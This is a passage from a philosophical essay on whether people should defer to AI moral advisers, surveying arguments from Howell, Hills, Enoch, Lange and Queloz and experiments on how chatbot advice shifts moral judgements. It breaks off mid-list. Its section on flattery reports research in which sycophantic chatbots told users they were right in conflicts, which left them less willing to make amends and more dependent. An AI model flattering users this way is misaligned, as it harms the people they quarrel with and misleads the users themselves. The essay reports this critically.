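Landes and colleagues think moral skill is valuable in itself, unlike map reading, which is worth learning only because it gets people to places. Someone who loses the ability to read maps by relying on satellite navigation may gain a more useful skill, but no amount of skill at cooking or driving could make up for losing the ability to judge morally. One of their reasons is that moral skills help people develop virtuous characters, though strictly this makes the skills valuable for what they lead to. Their other reason is that moral skill is part of being human, whether or not it leads to virtue. They quote Vallor's remark that people would be "diminished as creatures" if they were utterly helpless to act justly and compassionately without technology.

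Many people would share this reaction to utter helplessness. But the woman in the example still judges rightly in 60% of the cases she faces alone, so she is not helpless. Someone could agree with Vallor that losing all moral skill would be terrible and still think that a decline from 70% to 60% was an acceptable trade-off.

Another argument appeals to what people can take credit for. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* proposes that technologies, including AI, should help people recognise and respond to moral reasons, so that they still improve mainly through their own agency. Critical reflection and engagement with reasons are plausibly much of what makes moral improvement valuable. If Maria spent years learning to put her mother's interests before her own convenience, she achieved something that she would not have achieved by following instructions. In a passage quoted in *Smarter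 Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, Harris argues that people who claim to act morally must always be ready to give a reasoned defence of what they do. Citing an app's instructions would hardly meet that requirement.

Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* draws the strongest conclusion, which is that the only acceptable use of artificial intelligence is to support people's own moral and intellectual improvement. This goes well beyond the claim that moral skill has some value of its own. It seems to rule out software whose only benefit is finding more tumours.

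The main argument on the other side concerns the people whom mistakes harm. Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that preventing harm to victims justifies the God Machine's limits on freedom. The case for obeying an adviser is easier to make, because the user consents and can stop. If the adviser is available 90% of the time, the woman who chooses the Socratic one will act wrongly in 70 more of every 1,000 cases. Other people will suffer most of the harm from these mistakes, while she gains better judgement. If she told them she had known about the more reliable adviser but wanted to develop her character, they could fairly answer that a person of good character would have cared more about them.

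A defender can reply that judging for oneself can be valuable for its own sake without outweighing everything else. Parents let children settle their own quarrels, knowing that they will sometimes be unfair, because the unfairness is usually small and the children need to learn. Adults might likewise accept some extra mistakes about eggs, chores and awkward emails so that they can judge for themselves. This reply is much less convincing in intensive care. If an adviser really were more reliable than the doctors there, a patient's family could hardly be expected to accept a worse decision to keep the doctors in practice, especially when the doctors could practise on past cases without putting patients at risk.

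## When it is right to follow a moral verdict one has not worked out oneself

A patient's family might want doctors to follow an AI adviser that is more reliable than the doctors are. But many of those relatives would find it odd if a doctor told them that stopping treatment would be wrong and, when asked why, could only cite the AI adviser's verdict. This would be moral deference, since she would not see for herself why her belief was true. Nobody would mind if she relied on software in the same way to tell them it would rain that afternoon.

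### Google Maps and Google Morals

*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) compares Google Maps with Google Morals, an imaginary app that would be just as quick to answer moral questions such as whether the taste of a steak justifies the animal's suffering. Howell sees nothing wrong with depending on Google Maps to get around New York, but depending on Google Morals seems to him a bad idea, even if there are objective moral truths and people know the app is reliable.

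Distrust of other people cannot fully explain why deferring on moral questions seems stranger than deferring on factual ones. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife was called Lanie should probably believe it again. If he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to adopt that belief for this reason alone, even though his earlier self had no motive to deceive him.

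How odd deference seems depends on what the person takes on trust. Suppose Adam's app tells him that patients with his father's injuries are usually in severe pain, and he concludes that he should let Zack die. He has deferred about a medical fact, which Howell thinks is usually unproblematic. If the app works out which of Adam's own values should prevail, it is what Howell calls a "moral calculator". Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if Adam does not know which values it used. Deference is most troubling when the app tells Adam that family ties count for nothing and he adopts this as a new value. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their adviser to be a moral calculator. A general chatbot can give Adam facts, weigh his values and introduce new ones in a single reply, and he may not notice which parts are facts and which are somebody else's values.

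Howell also distinguishes acting on advice from believing it. A man can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it suits him. Adam could likewise follow a verdict while unsure that it was right, and he would at least be honest about how much he knew.

### What a person who defers may lack

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which involves grasping why something is right or wrong. Semler's list of abilities comes from this account, on which understanding also requires the ability to reason in both directions between a verdict and its explanation. Suppose it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken because the birds suffer. Someone who understands this can conclude that buying the chicken is wrong when she learns about the suffering, and can give the suffering as the reason when she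 hears only the verdict. She can do the same for a similar case, such as farmed salmon.

A shopper who relies only on an app's verdict may know that buying the chicken is wrong but have no idea whether buying the salmon is wrong too.

Hills also thinks that right actions done out of deference lack moral worth. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but in her view he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees. He thinks a woman who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so.

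Howell doubts that understanding is all that matters. He imagines Ursula, who is bad at explaining her moral views and following sophisticated arguments, but who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. She is admirable even though she lacks most of the abilities Hills describes. He also imagines Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, and who asks Google Morals which side is right. Once Sam has the answer, he can explain every verdict that follows from it, but he still seems to lack something.

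According to Howell, Sam's belief is not connected to the rest of Sam's character. Virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that support one another, and an app can supply only the belief. Someone who accepts the app's verdict that she should give to the poor may feel no sympathy for them and resent every payment. Hills replies that beliefs people reach by themselves can be just as isolated, since a person may simply see that helping the needy is right without caring very much. She adds that trusting a reliable source could be a first step towards a better-connected set of beliefs.

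Neither Hills nor Howell concludes that people should never defer. Hills called it "unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions for themselves, in an earlier passage that Zhuang quotes in *Moral testimony*. She is more cautious in her 2013 article, where she holds that deferring is usually less than ideal but that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell faults the person who needs to defer rather than the act of deferring. He allows that people who could learn a moral truth for themselves only at substantial sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer.

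The argument for withholding verdicts has a gap. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on someone's word is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored it. That seems logically right to me, and everyday experience supports it.

Refusing to hear the app's verdict on chicken does not help a shopper understand the matter. If she hears the verdict, she can still try to work out why it might be true.

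### Being told and being shown

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe two ways of learning that it is raining. Rahij can tell Sonja, who takes his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see the rain. In their terms, he acts as an authority if he tells her but inspires her if he points, because pointing prompts her to learn something she then knows without relying on him.

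An insincere or mindless source can also inspire people. Sonja and Rahij are scientists who often jokingly accuse each other of getting the statistics wrong in a new paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she notices a real mistake. Rahij was not serious and did not know about the mistake. Similarly, an AI adviser can help someone see a moral truth without having beliefs, good intentions or expertise. Most doubts about whether advisers could be moral agents therefore matter little for this use of them.

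An adviser can inspire without asking questions. Landes and colleagues allow that an inspiring adviser might assert that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure, as long as the user treats the claim as something to test. A pointed question about whether someone is *sure* she wants the steak can work as an instruction. So whether an adviser inspires or instructs depends on how the user takes its output, which designers only partly control. People will ignore an adviser they don't take seriously, as Sonja usually ignores the joke, and obey one they take too seriously.

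Landes and colleagues accept that people can learn by inspiration only what they have the patience and ability to see. This limit is serious in moral matters. Klincewicz's racist, John, could look where the adviser pointed and see nothing wrong. Hills reports Karen Jones's milder example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtler cases, even when women show him their evidence. Jones thinks he should take their word. If he waited to see the sexism himself, the women would have to put up with it in the meantime.

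### Why deferring may be a duty

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues that relying on other people about morality is no more problematic than relying on them about anything else. Much ordinary moral advice seems to support this view. Suppose Nadia and her brother disagree about how to share the cost of their mother's care. She knows she resents him, so she asks a friend who is fond of them both what would be fair, and pays what the friend says. Few people would think less of her for relying on the friend's judgment.

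According to Hills, Sliwa argues that in the examples where moral deference seems odd, something other than the deference is wrong. In some, the person does not know that it is wrong to kill the innocent, and we are disturbed that they had to ask. Others concern disputed questions such as eating meat, where nobody has good reason to think a particular adviser reliable. In others, the person seems to be trying to avoid responsibility.

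That last suspicion explains much of the unease about Adam and his sound sleep. It would not apply if he had consulted the app because he knew grief was distorting his judgement. The point about disputed questions helps him less, because people disagree deeply about whether a son may let his father die to save three strangers.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further than Sliwa and holds that people have a moral obligation, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes a duty, and it can even be admirable. The risk usually falls on somebody else. A driver who cannot judge distances at night does wrong if he ignores a passenger who can, even if he gets everyone home safely. Nadia would treat her brother similarly if she insisted on her own resentful idea of a fair share.

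Another argument against deference rests on other people's interests. Landes and colleagues take it from Fileva, who thinks that everyone has a duty to exercise their own moral judgement. Communities find and correct moral mistakes together, so people who always defer are free-riding on those who think for themselves. This is a good reason for a society not to let everyone obey one adviser, but a much weaker reason for Nadia to risk cheating her brother this month.

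### When the person and the adviser disagree

Enoch's argument depends on the adviser being more reliable than the person, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take again the woman who judges rightly 70% of the time and has an adviser that is right 90% of the time. Suppose that she faces only yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to go wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on any others. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

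| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She is right** | 630 | 70 |
| **She is wrong** | 270 | 30 |

She and the adviser disagree about 340 questions, and the adviser is right about 270 of them, or 79%. This is lower than its overall accuracy of 90% because her disagreement is some evidence that the adviser has made a mistake. She should still normally follow it, since her own answer is right in only 21% of these cases. They agree about the other 660 questions and are right about 630 of them, or about 95%.

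Following the adviser may still be wrong if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose she thinks a patient's treatment should continue and the adviser recommends stopping it. If stopping and continuing are right equally often overall, the adviser is right in 270 such cases for every 70 in which she is. She therefore does less expected harm by refusing if wrongly stopping treatment is more than about four times as bad as wrongly continuing it (270 ÷ 70 ≈ 3.9).

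Her 70% is also an average. She may be certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and be right in 99% of the cases where she feels that certain. If the adviser disagreed with her in one of those cases, it would have only about an 8% chance of being right.

In practice, the adviser's errors and hers are unlikely to be independent, because a chatbot learns from writing produced by the society its users grew up in. If both are as accurate as before, shared errors make the adviser's verdict more credible when the two disagree. Suppose the adviser's 100 errors are all on questions that she also gets wrong. They then disagree about only 200 questions, and the adviser is right about all of them.

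Agreement between her and the chatbot becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is right. They agree about 800 questions and are both wrong about 100 of these, so a shared answer is right 87.5% of the time instead of 95%. If she checked each verdict against her conscience, she would miss all 100 errors. A second chatbot trained on much the same text might miss them too.

Doubts about the 90% figure do more to weaken the case for deferring. Suppose she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. She should then expect it to be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time, the same as her own accuracy, so when they disagree she has no more reason to follow its verdict than her own. If those are the only two possibilities, Enoch's argument gives her a reason to defer only if she is more than 50% confident in the higher figure.

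### Checking an adviser without an answer key

A figure like 90% is hard to establish because, as Richter pointed out, there is no agreed benchmark. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers evaluating the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Suppose such a test has 1,000 questions and an adviser gives the accepted answer to 900 of them, but only 800 of the accepted answers are right. The adviser scores 90% whether its other 100 answers all correct mistakes in the answer key or are all new mistakes. In the first case it is right 900 times, and in the second 700 times, which is no better than the woman manages alone.

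Howell discusses a related difficulty about human experts. A person can establish that an expert has usually been right about morality only if she can already recognise the moral truth, and then she hardly needs the expert. He replies that she could test the expert on questions she judges well and then defer on others. He also points out that people trust scientists whose work they could never check, usually because other people vouch for them. His first suggestion would mean testing an AI adviser on clear cases, such as cruelty and broken promises, and then trusting it on hard ones.

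*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) gives a reason to doubt that step. A language model can use some truths in a field as a guide to the rest if they fit together as a system. Queloz argues that to the extent that truths about what matters and what people should do are not systematic, a model cannot do this. For example, it may be true that Adam owes his father loyalty and that three lives matter more than one, without these truths together settling what he should do. An adviser could then answer every clear question correctly and still be a poor guide to Zack's case. Adam would face the same difficulty if he extrapolated from clear cases himself, but Queloz concludes that human agency has to play a greater part where such truths are not systematic.

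In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) denies that current language models reason morally, because they cannot work out for themselves which principles they should follow. Lu compares a possible future system that could do so with AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go and whose original moves professionals began to study. But players had good reason to learn from AlphaGo's strange moves because it won. No comparable result would show whether a strange moral verdict was right, so people might be unable to tell an insight from a mistake.

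What it means for an adviser to be reliable also depends on what moral truths are. Realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them. If so, nobody has a list of the correct answers to check an adviser against, so people have to look for indirect evidence. They could check whether the adviser is consistent, or whether careful judges who started from different views come to agree with it. Researchers could also train a system only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it condemns slavery. That test assumes that people today are right about slavery, but few realists would doubt that.

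Realists also have to explain why moral deference seems odd, a puzzle Sarah McGrath has raised. If moral facts are like facts of geography, some people should know more of them than others, and consulting those people should be as normal as asking for directions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness by comparing moral deference to deferring to someone no better placed to know than oneself. If that is correct, people would have no reason to be suspicious of an adviser they had good grounds to think better placed than themselves, though those grounds would still be hard to get.

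Anti-realists deny that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes in this way, and some of them can define reliability more clearly. If what is right for Adam depends on the values he would hold after careful reflection, a reliable adviser is one that predicts his considered view. He can test it by reflecting for a year and seeing whether he agrees. The drawback is that a sincere racist could have an equally reliable adviser. Hills notes that simple anti-realist theories easily explain why people should not defer to one another, while more sophisticated ones that allow for moral knowledge face much the same puzzle as realism. An error theorist, who thinks that all claims about right and wrong are false, would have to conclude that neither the adviser nor anyone else ever gives a correct moral verdict.

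Nadia does not need to settle any of this before she takes advice about her mother's care. She and her brother agree that they should share the cost fairly, and she mainly needs help to keep resentment from distorting her judgement. Deference is easiest to justify in cases like hers, where people accept the same principles but make mistakes out of self-interest, haste or ignorance. Hardly anyone needs an adviser to tell them that torture for fun is wrong, and where careful people remain divided, as they do about Zack, it is hard to see what could support a figure like 90%.

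### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Someone with good grounds for trusting an adviser still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this question for fields such as medicine and finance. One answer, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that a reliable system's output should replace the user's reasons altogether. Its supporters appeal to the system's track record. In the example with 1,000 questions, the woman is right 900 times if she always follows the adviser, and she would do worse if she used her own answer on some questions picked at random.

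Lange prefers a total-evidence account, on which the adviser's output is one reason, often a weighty one, that the user adds to those she already has. This can produce better results than always following the adviser if she knows when to trust herself. Suppose she feels sure about 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 196 of them right, but gets only 504 of the other 800 right. If the adviser is right 90% of the time in both groups, she can keep her own answer when she feels sure and follow the adviser otherwise, and she will get 196 + 720 = 916 right. But prejudiced people often feel very sure, and if she were right about only 160 of the 200, her total would fall to 880, below the 900 she would get by always following the adviser.

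Lange also worries that people will assume an accurate system has already taken their own reasons into account. And if a system gives only an answer, a user who drops her reasons in favour of it may be left with none at all. He therefore proposes that users defer by default to a system of established reliability, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
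- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases the user defers, so Lange's rule looks more like obedience with exceptions than like weighing reasons. But for moral advice, the exceptions would cover many cases. It is unclear how one would validate an adviser on Adam's question, and Adam surely knows things about his father that he has not typed in. Lange thinks that few current AI systems would easily meet his requirements even in technical fields.

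The total-evidence account is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid AI advisers from giving verdicts. If Adam treats the app's verdict as one consideration among several, it doesn't settle the matter any more than a friend's opinion would. It might be useful, particularly if it surprised him.

Some objections to deferring to AI would remain even if its verdicts were always right. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, it can be unjust for a non-human entity to make the decision, even if human experts agree with the result. Respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. A doctor who considers an AI's verdict and then decides can own the decision, but it is less clear that she does if she has deferred completely and could not explain it to the patient. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026), an article in an undergraduate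 philosophy journal, is more hopeful, holding that artificial moral agents need not undermine practical wisdom.

### Personalised and general advisers

Queloz had stressed that practical deliberation is personal. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, replied that this counts in favour of general advisers over personalised ones. The reply is surprising because, if the right answer to a moral question depends partly on who is asking, it seems natural to want an adviser that knows its user well.

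An app that has learned Adam's values from ten years of his messages, for example, might predict quite well what his past self would do. But in deciding about his father, Adam may also be deciding what sort of son he wants to be, and his old messages cannot settle that. If the app presented his past priorities as the answer, he could easily mistake a prediction about himself for a reason to act that way. If a general adviser instead told him how various people have thought about such choices, it would be clear to him that he still had to decide for himself.

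This conflicts with Howell's view that deferring to a verdict drawn from one's own values is less troubling than taking over someone else's. The conflict arises only if the general adviser gives verdicts, because if it gives only facts and reasons, Adam has no verdict to defer to. An adviser can also know a user's circumstances without copying his values. One that had read Zack's medical records and knew what he used to say about illness would be better informed about the case without assuming that Adam's past preferences were correct.

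In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops Leuenberger's argument but thinks general advisers have fundamental limitations too. If moral truths do not form a system, an adviser trained on everyone's opinions cannot simply work out the answer to Adam's question from those opinions, just as a personalised adviser cannot simply work it out from Adam's own.

Queloz raised a political objection to Lang's proposal for personalised advisers that reason together with their users in another commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). He fears that personalisation will help stabilise domination by turning structural injustices into challenges for individuals to overcome. He proposes that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms such advisers use, and that some civic burdens should not be personalised.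 Lang's reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, takes the main objection to be that reasoning together is not enough to protect users from manipulation or interference by bad actors.

The danger Queloz describes can arise even when no one means harm. Suppose a nurse tells her adviser that she keeps losing her temper on the ward and wants to be more patient. An adviser that works from her own goals may teach her to stay calm, when the problem is that the hospital has left six posts unfilled and she has good reason to complain. A general adviser could make the same mistake if it didn't ask how many staff were on her shift.

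## How people respond to moral advice from AI

The nurse is free to ignore either adviser. People who would allow verdicts rely on this freedom, and so do supporters of the enhancement-only view, who assume that someone given facts, questions and reasons will still do the judging. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have run a number of experiments to test what people do in practice. They usually show volunteers an invented dilemma and a piece of advice, then ask them what they think is right.

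### Advice with and without reasons

In the "bridge" version of the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it. Most people think it would be wrong to push him. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used this case to test whether people follow a chatbot because of the arguments it gives. Each participant first read a question about sacrificing one person to save five, with an answer that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. In half of the versions the researchers cut out the argument and left only the recommendation. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. These are the proportions of the 1,269 participants who then said it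 was right to push the stranger:

| Adviser and form of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

Reversing ChatGPT's advice changed the proportion by 43 percentage points when the advice came with an argument and by 54 when it did not. Krügel and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between these two kinds of advice, or between the two advisers.

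These participants accepted a bare recommendation as often as one with reasons. That is a problem for the view that AI may give verdicts as long as it also gives reasons, because the reasons are supposed to let users check a verdict before they accept it. Someone who treats a verdict as evidence, as Lange recommends, should sometimes move towards it, so changing one's mind after hearing advice is not in itself a failure to think. But ChatGPT had given opposite answers to essentially the same question, so its advice was hardly evidence.

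Krügel and colleagues think that people find dilemmas unpleasant, welcome any way out, and find a justification afterwards. When the advice included an argument, participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than participants who followed the human moral adviser rated that adviser's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet the ChatGPT group rated the same wording as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). These ratings fit the explanation, although they were collected after the judgements and only from people who had followed the advice.

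The size of the effect probably does not carry over to other moral questions. The researchers chose the bridge case because earlier work had shown that advice has a surprisingly strong influence on it. They also excluded participants who could not say afterwards what the advice was or who gave it. People who follow advice may remember it better than people who dismiss it, in which case these exclusions would exaggerate its effect.

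Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons made a large difference. They asked 165 people in Moscow to judge 18 dilemmas in one of four situations. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, though a researcher was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as that an option would save more lives. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that the researchers expected participants to find wrong.

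People who heard the voice give reasons conformed 0.8 standard deviations more than people who heard only its answers, which psychologists usually count as a large effect. They conformed about as much as people who faced the six actors. Venerina and colleagues call the influence of the voice and the actors "functionally equivalent", but each group had only about 41 members, and a study of that size could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation. The paper also leaves some doubt about what it measured. It defines conformity in one place as the share of answers that agreed with the adviser and in another as closeness to answers derived from the control group. It describes the advice as deontological, meaning based on moral rules such as the rule against killing, but one justification it quotes appeals to the number of lives saved.

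Taken at face value, the two results may differ because of how the experiments were designed. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment received one recommendation from a chatbot that many of them would have heard of. The Moscow participants repeatedly heard answers they disagreed with from an unfamiliar machine. After several strange answers without explanation, they could naturally conclude that the machine was faulty, and in interviews some of them said it must be undertrained. The same answers seemed considered when they came with a short justification. Strangeness alone can't explain the difference, because pushing a man off a bridge also strikes most people as wrong, and 77% approved of it when ChatGPT recommended it without giving reasons. Reasons may therefore matter most when an adviser keeps giving answers that its user finds hard to accept. The experiments also differed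 in country, language, setting and how they measured influence, and only a study that varied these one at a time could establish why the results differ.

Even in Moscow, it is unclear whether people weighed the reasons. One participant said of the machine that gave them, "He probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him." This man seems to have taken the reasons partly as a sign that the machine was qualified to give moral advice. Researchers could test this by giving some participants good reasons and others irrelevant ones. If both worked equally well, the reasons would be increasing the adviser's authority rather than participants' understanding.

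The Moscow participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people were often only pretending to agree. Among those who heard the machine's reasons, the figure was 2.6%, so they apparently meant what they said. Some of them told the interviewers that the decision had been entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues infer that an AI system's reasons may change attitudes for longer than social pressure does, but to show this they would have had to question people again weeks later.

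Neither experiment tested enhancement-only advice, because every adviser gave a verdict. To test it, researchers would need to give one group a verdict, one group reasons without a recommendation, one group only questions, and one group no advice, then have everyone judge a new case alone some weeks later. It would also help to let participants argue back. Both teams fixed the advice in advance, but someone who doubts a chatbot's answer today can ask it to defend that answer or argue for the other side.

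### When people have already decided

Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, reports four studies comparing AI and human advice. The first used a wider range of dilemmas than the bridge experiment and found much weaker effects. Its 1,168 participants, mostly students, worked through nine dilemmas, some trivial and some about life and death. Before deciding, all but a control group read two or three sentences of advice that recommended one option and gave a reason. ChatGPT had written all of the advice, but half of those who read it believed it came from a human expert.

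Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when people thought it came from an AI system and by 78% when they thought it came from the expert. For a typical participant facing a typical dilemma, the probability of that choice rose from about 42% to about 56%. Utilitarian advice had no reliable effect from either source. Overall, people's choices matched the AI system's advice 55% of the time and the expert's 54%. Wolff had assigned the direction of the advice at random, so someone who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. In the bridge experiment, choices matched ChatGPT's advice about 72% of the time when it came with an argument.

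The second study used 20 everyday dilemmas. Both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's choices, and it again made no difference whether they thought the advice came from a person or a machine. In the third study, participants received advice from both at once. They mostly followed the advisers when the two agreed. When the advisers disagreed, participants went by what each recommended and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for the human.

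The fourth study is the most relevant to someone like Adam, who may have an opinion before he opens the app. For each of four dilemmas, 358 people first made a choice. They then read two sentences of advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to choose the same way again. When the advice opposed their first choice, they kept that choice in 85% of cases. The rest switched, at rates that depended on what the adviser recommended:

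| Advice against the first choice | Switched after human advice | Switched after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Be altruistic | 35% | 25% |
| Follow the moral rule | 23% | 17% |
| Be selfish | 11% | 11% |
| Do what saves more lives | 10% | 7% |

The differences between human and AI advice were too small, given the sample size, to be distinguished from chance. Wolff suggests that altruistic and rule-based advice brings people who have departed from a common moral norm back to it. This is plausible, and the first study's results also suggest it. But altruistic advice could only oppose people who had first chosen the selfish option, and some of them may already have felt guilty.

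Wolff also claims that people who did not switch still moved towards the advice, because their ratings on a sliding scale differed greatly depending on what the adviser had recommended. The analysis cannot establish this, because it includes only cases in which the advice opposed the person's first choice. Everyone advised to be altruistic had therefore first chosen the selfish option, and vice versa, so the two groups would have given different ratings even without reading the advice. Measuring a shift would require a rating from each person before the advice, but participants had only chosen between two options at that point.

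The study still suggests having users record their own judgement before they see the adviser's, as a simple precaution. Adam would then have thought about the question at least once and would have something to compare with the app's verdict. A defender of verdicts could easily accept this. However, no group in the fourth study received the same advice before choosing, so the study cannot show how much recording a judgement first protects users. People may also keep their first answer because they dislike contradicting themselves, which doesn't help if that answer was wrong.

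### Distrust and influence

People distrust moral advice from machines, and one might hope that this leads them to discount it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom considered dilemmas such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into one with a single soldier. They gave their own view and then read a recommendation, which was the same whether the researchers described the adviser as a trained human expert or as an AI system.

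Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following it. The differences were modest, at 0.12, 0.25 and 0.22 in standardised units, where Myers and Everett regard 0.3 as small to medium. Participants' trust depended considerably more on whether they agreed with the recommendation than on whether the adviser was human. But agreeing with an AI adviser reassured them less about its future advice than agreeing with a human did. They seemed to take a good answer as a sign of good judgement when a human gave it, but to suspect it might be a fluke when a machine did.

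In Wolff's first study, receiving advice made people feel somewhat less responsible for their choices in the less serious dilemmas. If that also happens outside the laboratory, people who follow an AI adviser may feel less responsible for the result while others blame them more. Adam could leave the hospital with an easier conscience and then find that his relatives blame him more because he asked an app.

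Myers and Everett also found that people trust an adviser less for giving utilitarian advice, even after accounting for whether they agree with it, and that they expect AI advisers to be utilitarian. According to the University of Kent's summary of the project, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, this distrust covers advice to put a larger number of strangers before people close to home as well as advice to harm some people for the sake of others. If Adam's app told him to let his father die for the three patients, its advice would be close to both kinds, and he would probably be wary of it. He might be less careful with an app that told him family comes first, which is what most sons want to hear.

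People who distrust an adviser may still follow its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* describes this pattern on a larger scale.

The 2026 article reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The earlier, smaller bridge experiment had a similar result, with participants following ChatGPT's advice but giving it less moral authority than they gave a human adviser.

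AI moral advice can influence people who say they don't trust it. Someone who says she doesn't trust a machine's morals is judging the machine in general, perhaps by what she has read about AI. When she faces a hard case, she may still find its suggestion sensible, just as soldiers and committees often ignore the source of a good idea.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence that they judge an AI's moral advice independently. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants with the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, and those who did as it recommended gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These answers don't show whether they thought for themselves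 or took the advice and justified it afterwards, because they would have written much the same thing either way. According to Venerina and colleagues, earlier research by Krügel's group found that people underestimate how much ChatGPT's advice affects them.

### Flattery

Some readers rate AI advice highly when they judge it by its content. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers to dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column, written by the columnist and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The 187 judges included laypeople, business students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. They rated the two sets of answers about equally useful, and when they had to choose, 57% preferred the model's.

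These judges were reading about other people's problems. A person in a quarrel has an interest in hearing that she is right, and a chatbot can win her approval by saying so, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who received advice about a conflict from a sycophantic model with people who received it from a non-sycophantic one. The first group became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted their model more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. The paper warns that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people or those who know little about technology.

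User ratings are therefore a poor guide to the quality of moral advice. Training a chatbot to please its users could make its advice worse for the people those users have quarrelled with, who do not get to rate the answers. The paper's evidence about dependence is more limited. People who say they would return to a chatbot may not be relying on it for every disagreement a year later, and only a study that followed users for months could show how often they come to do so.

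An exploratory analysis in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests that the harm comes from neglecting the other person in a conflict. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their perspective. This matters for the enhancement-only view because an adviser can leave someone out without giving a verdict. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot about her brother, and it replies only by asking how long she has been doing more than her share, how his last message made her feel, and what she would need in order to feel respected. She would draw her own conclusion, but it would probably be unfair to him. Telling her bluntly that she owed him an apology might improve her moral reasoning more than those questions would.

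### Which adviser people choose, and what they let it do

A more encouraging study seems to show that people like an adviser to disagree with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies were these:

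- One chatbot recommended the party because being there shows that the user cares about her friend. It shared both the participant's presumed decision and her values.
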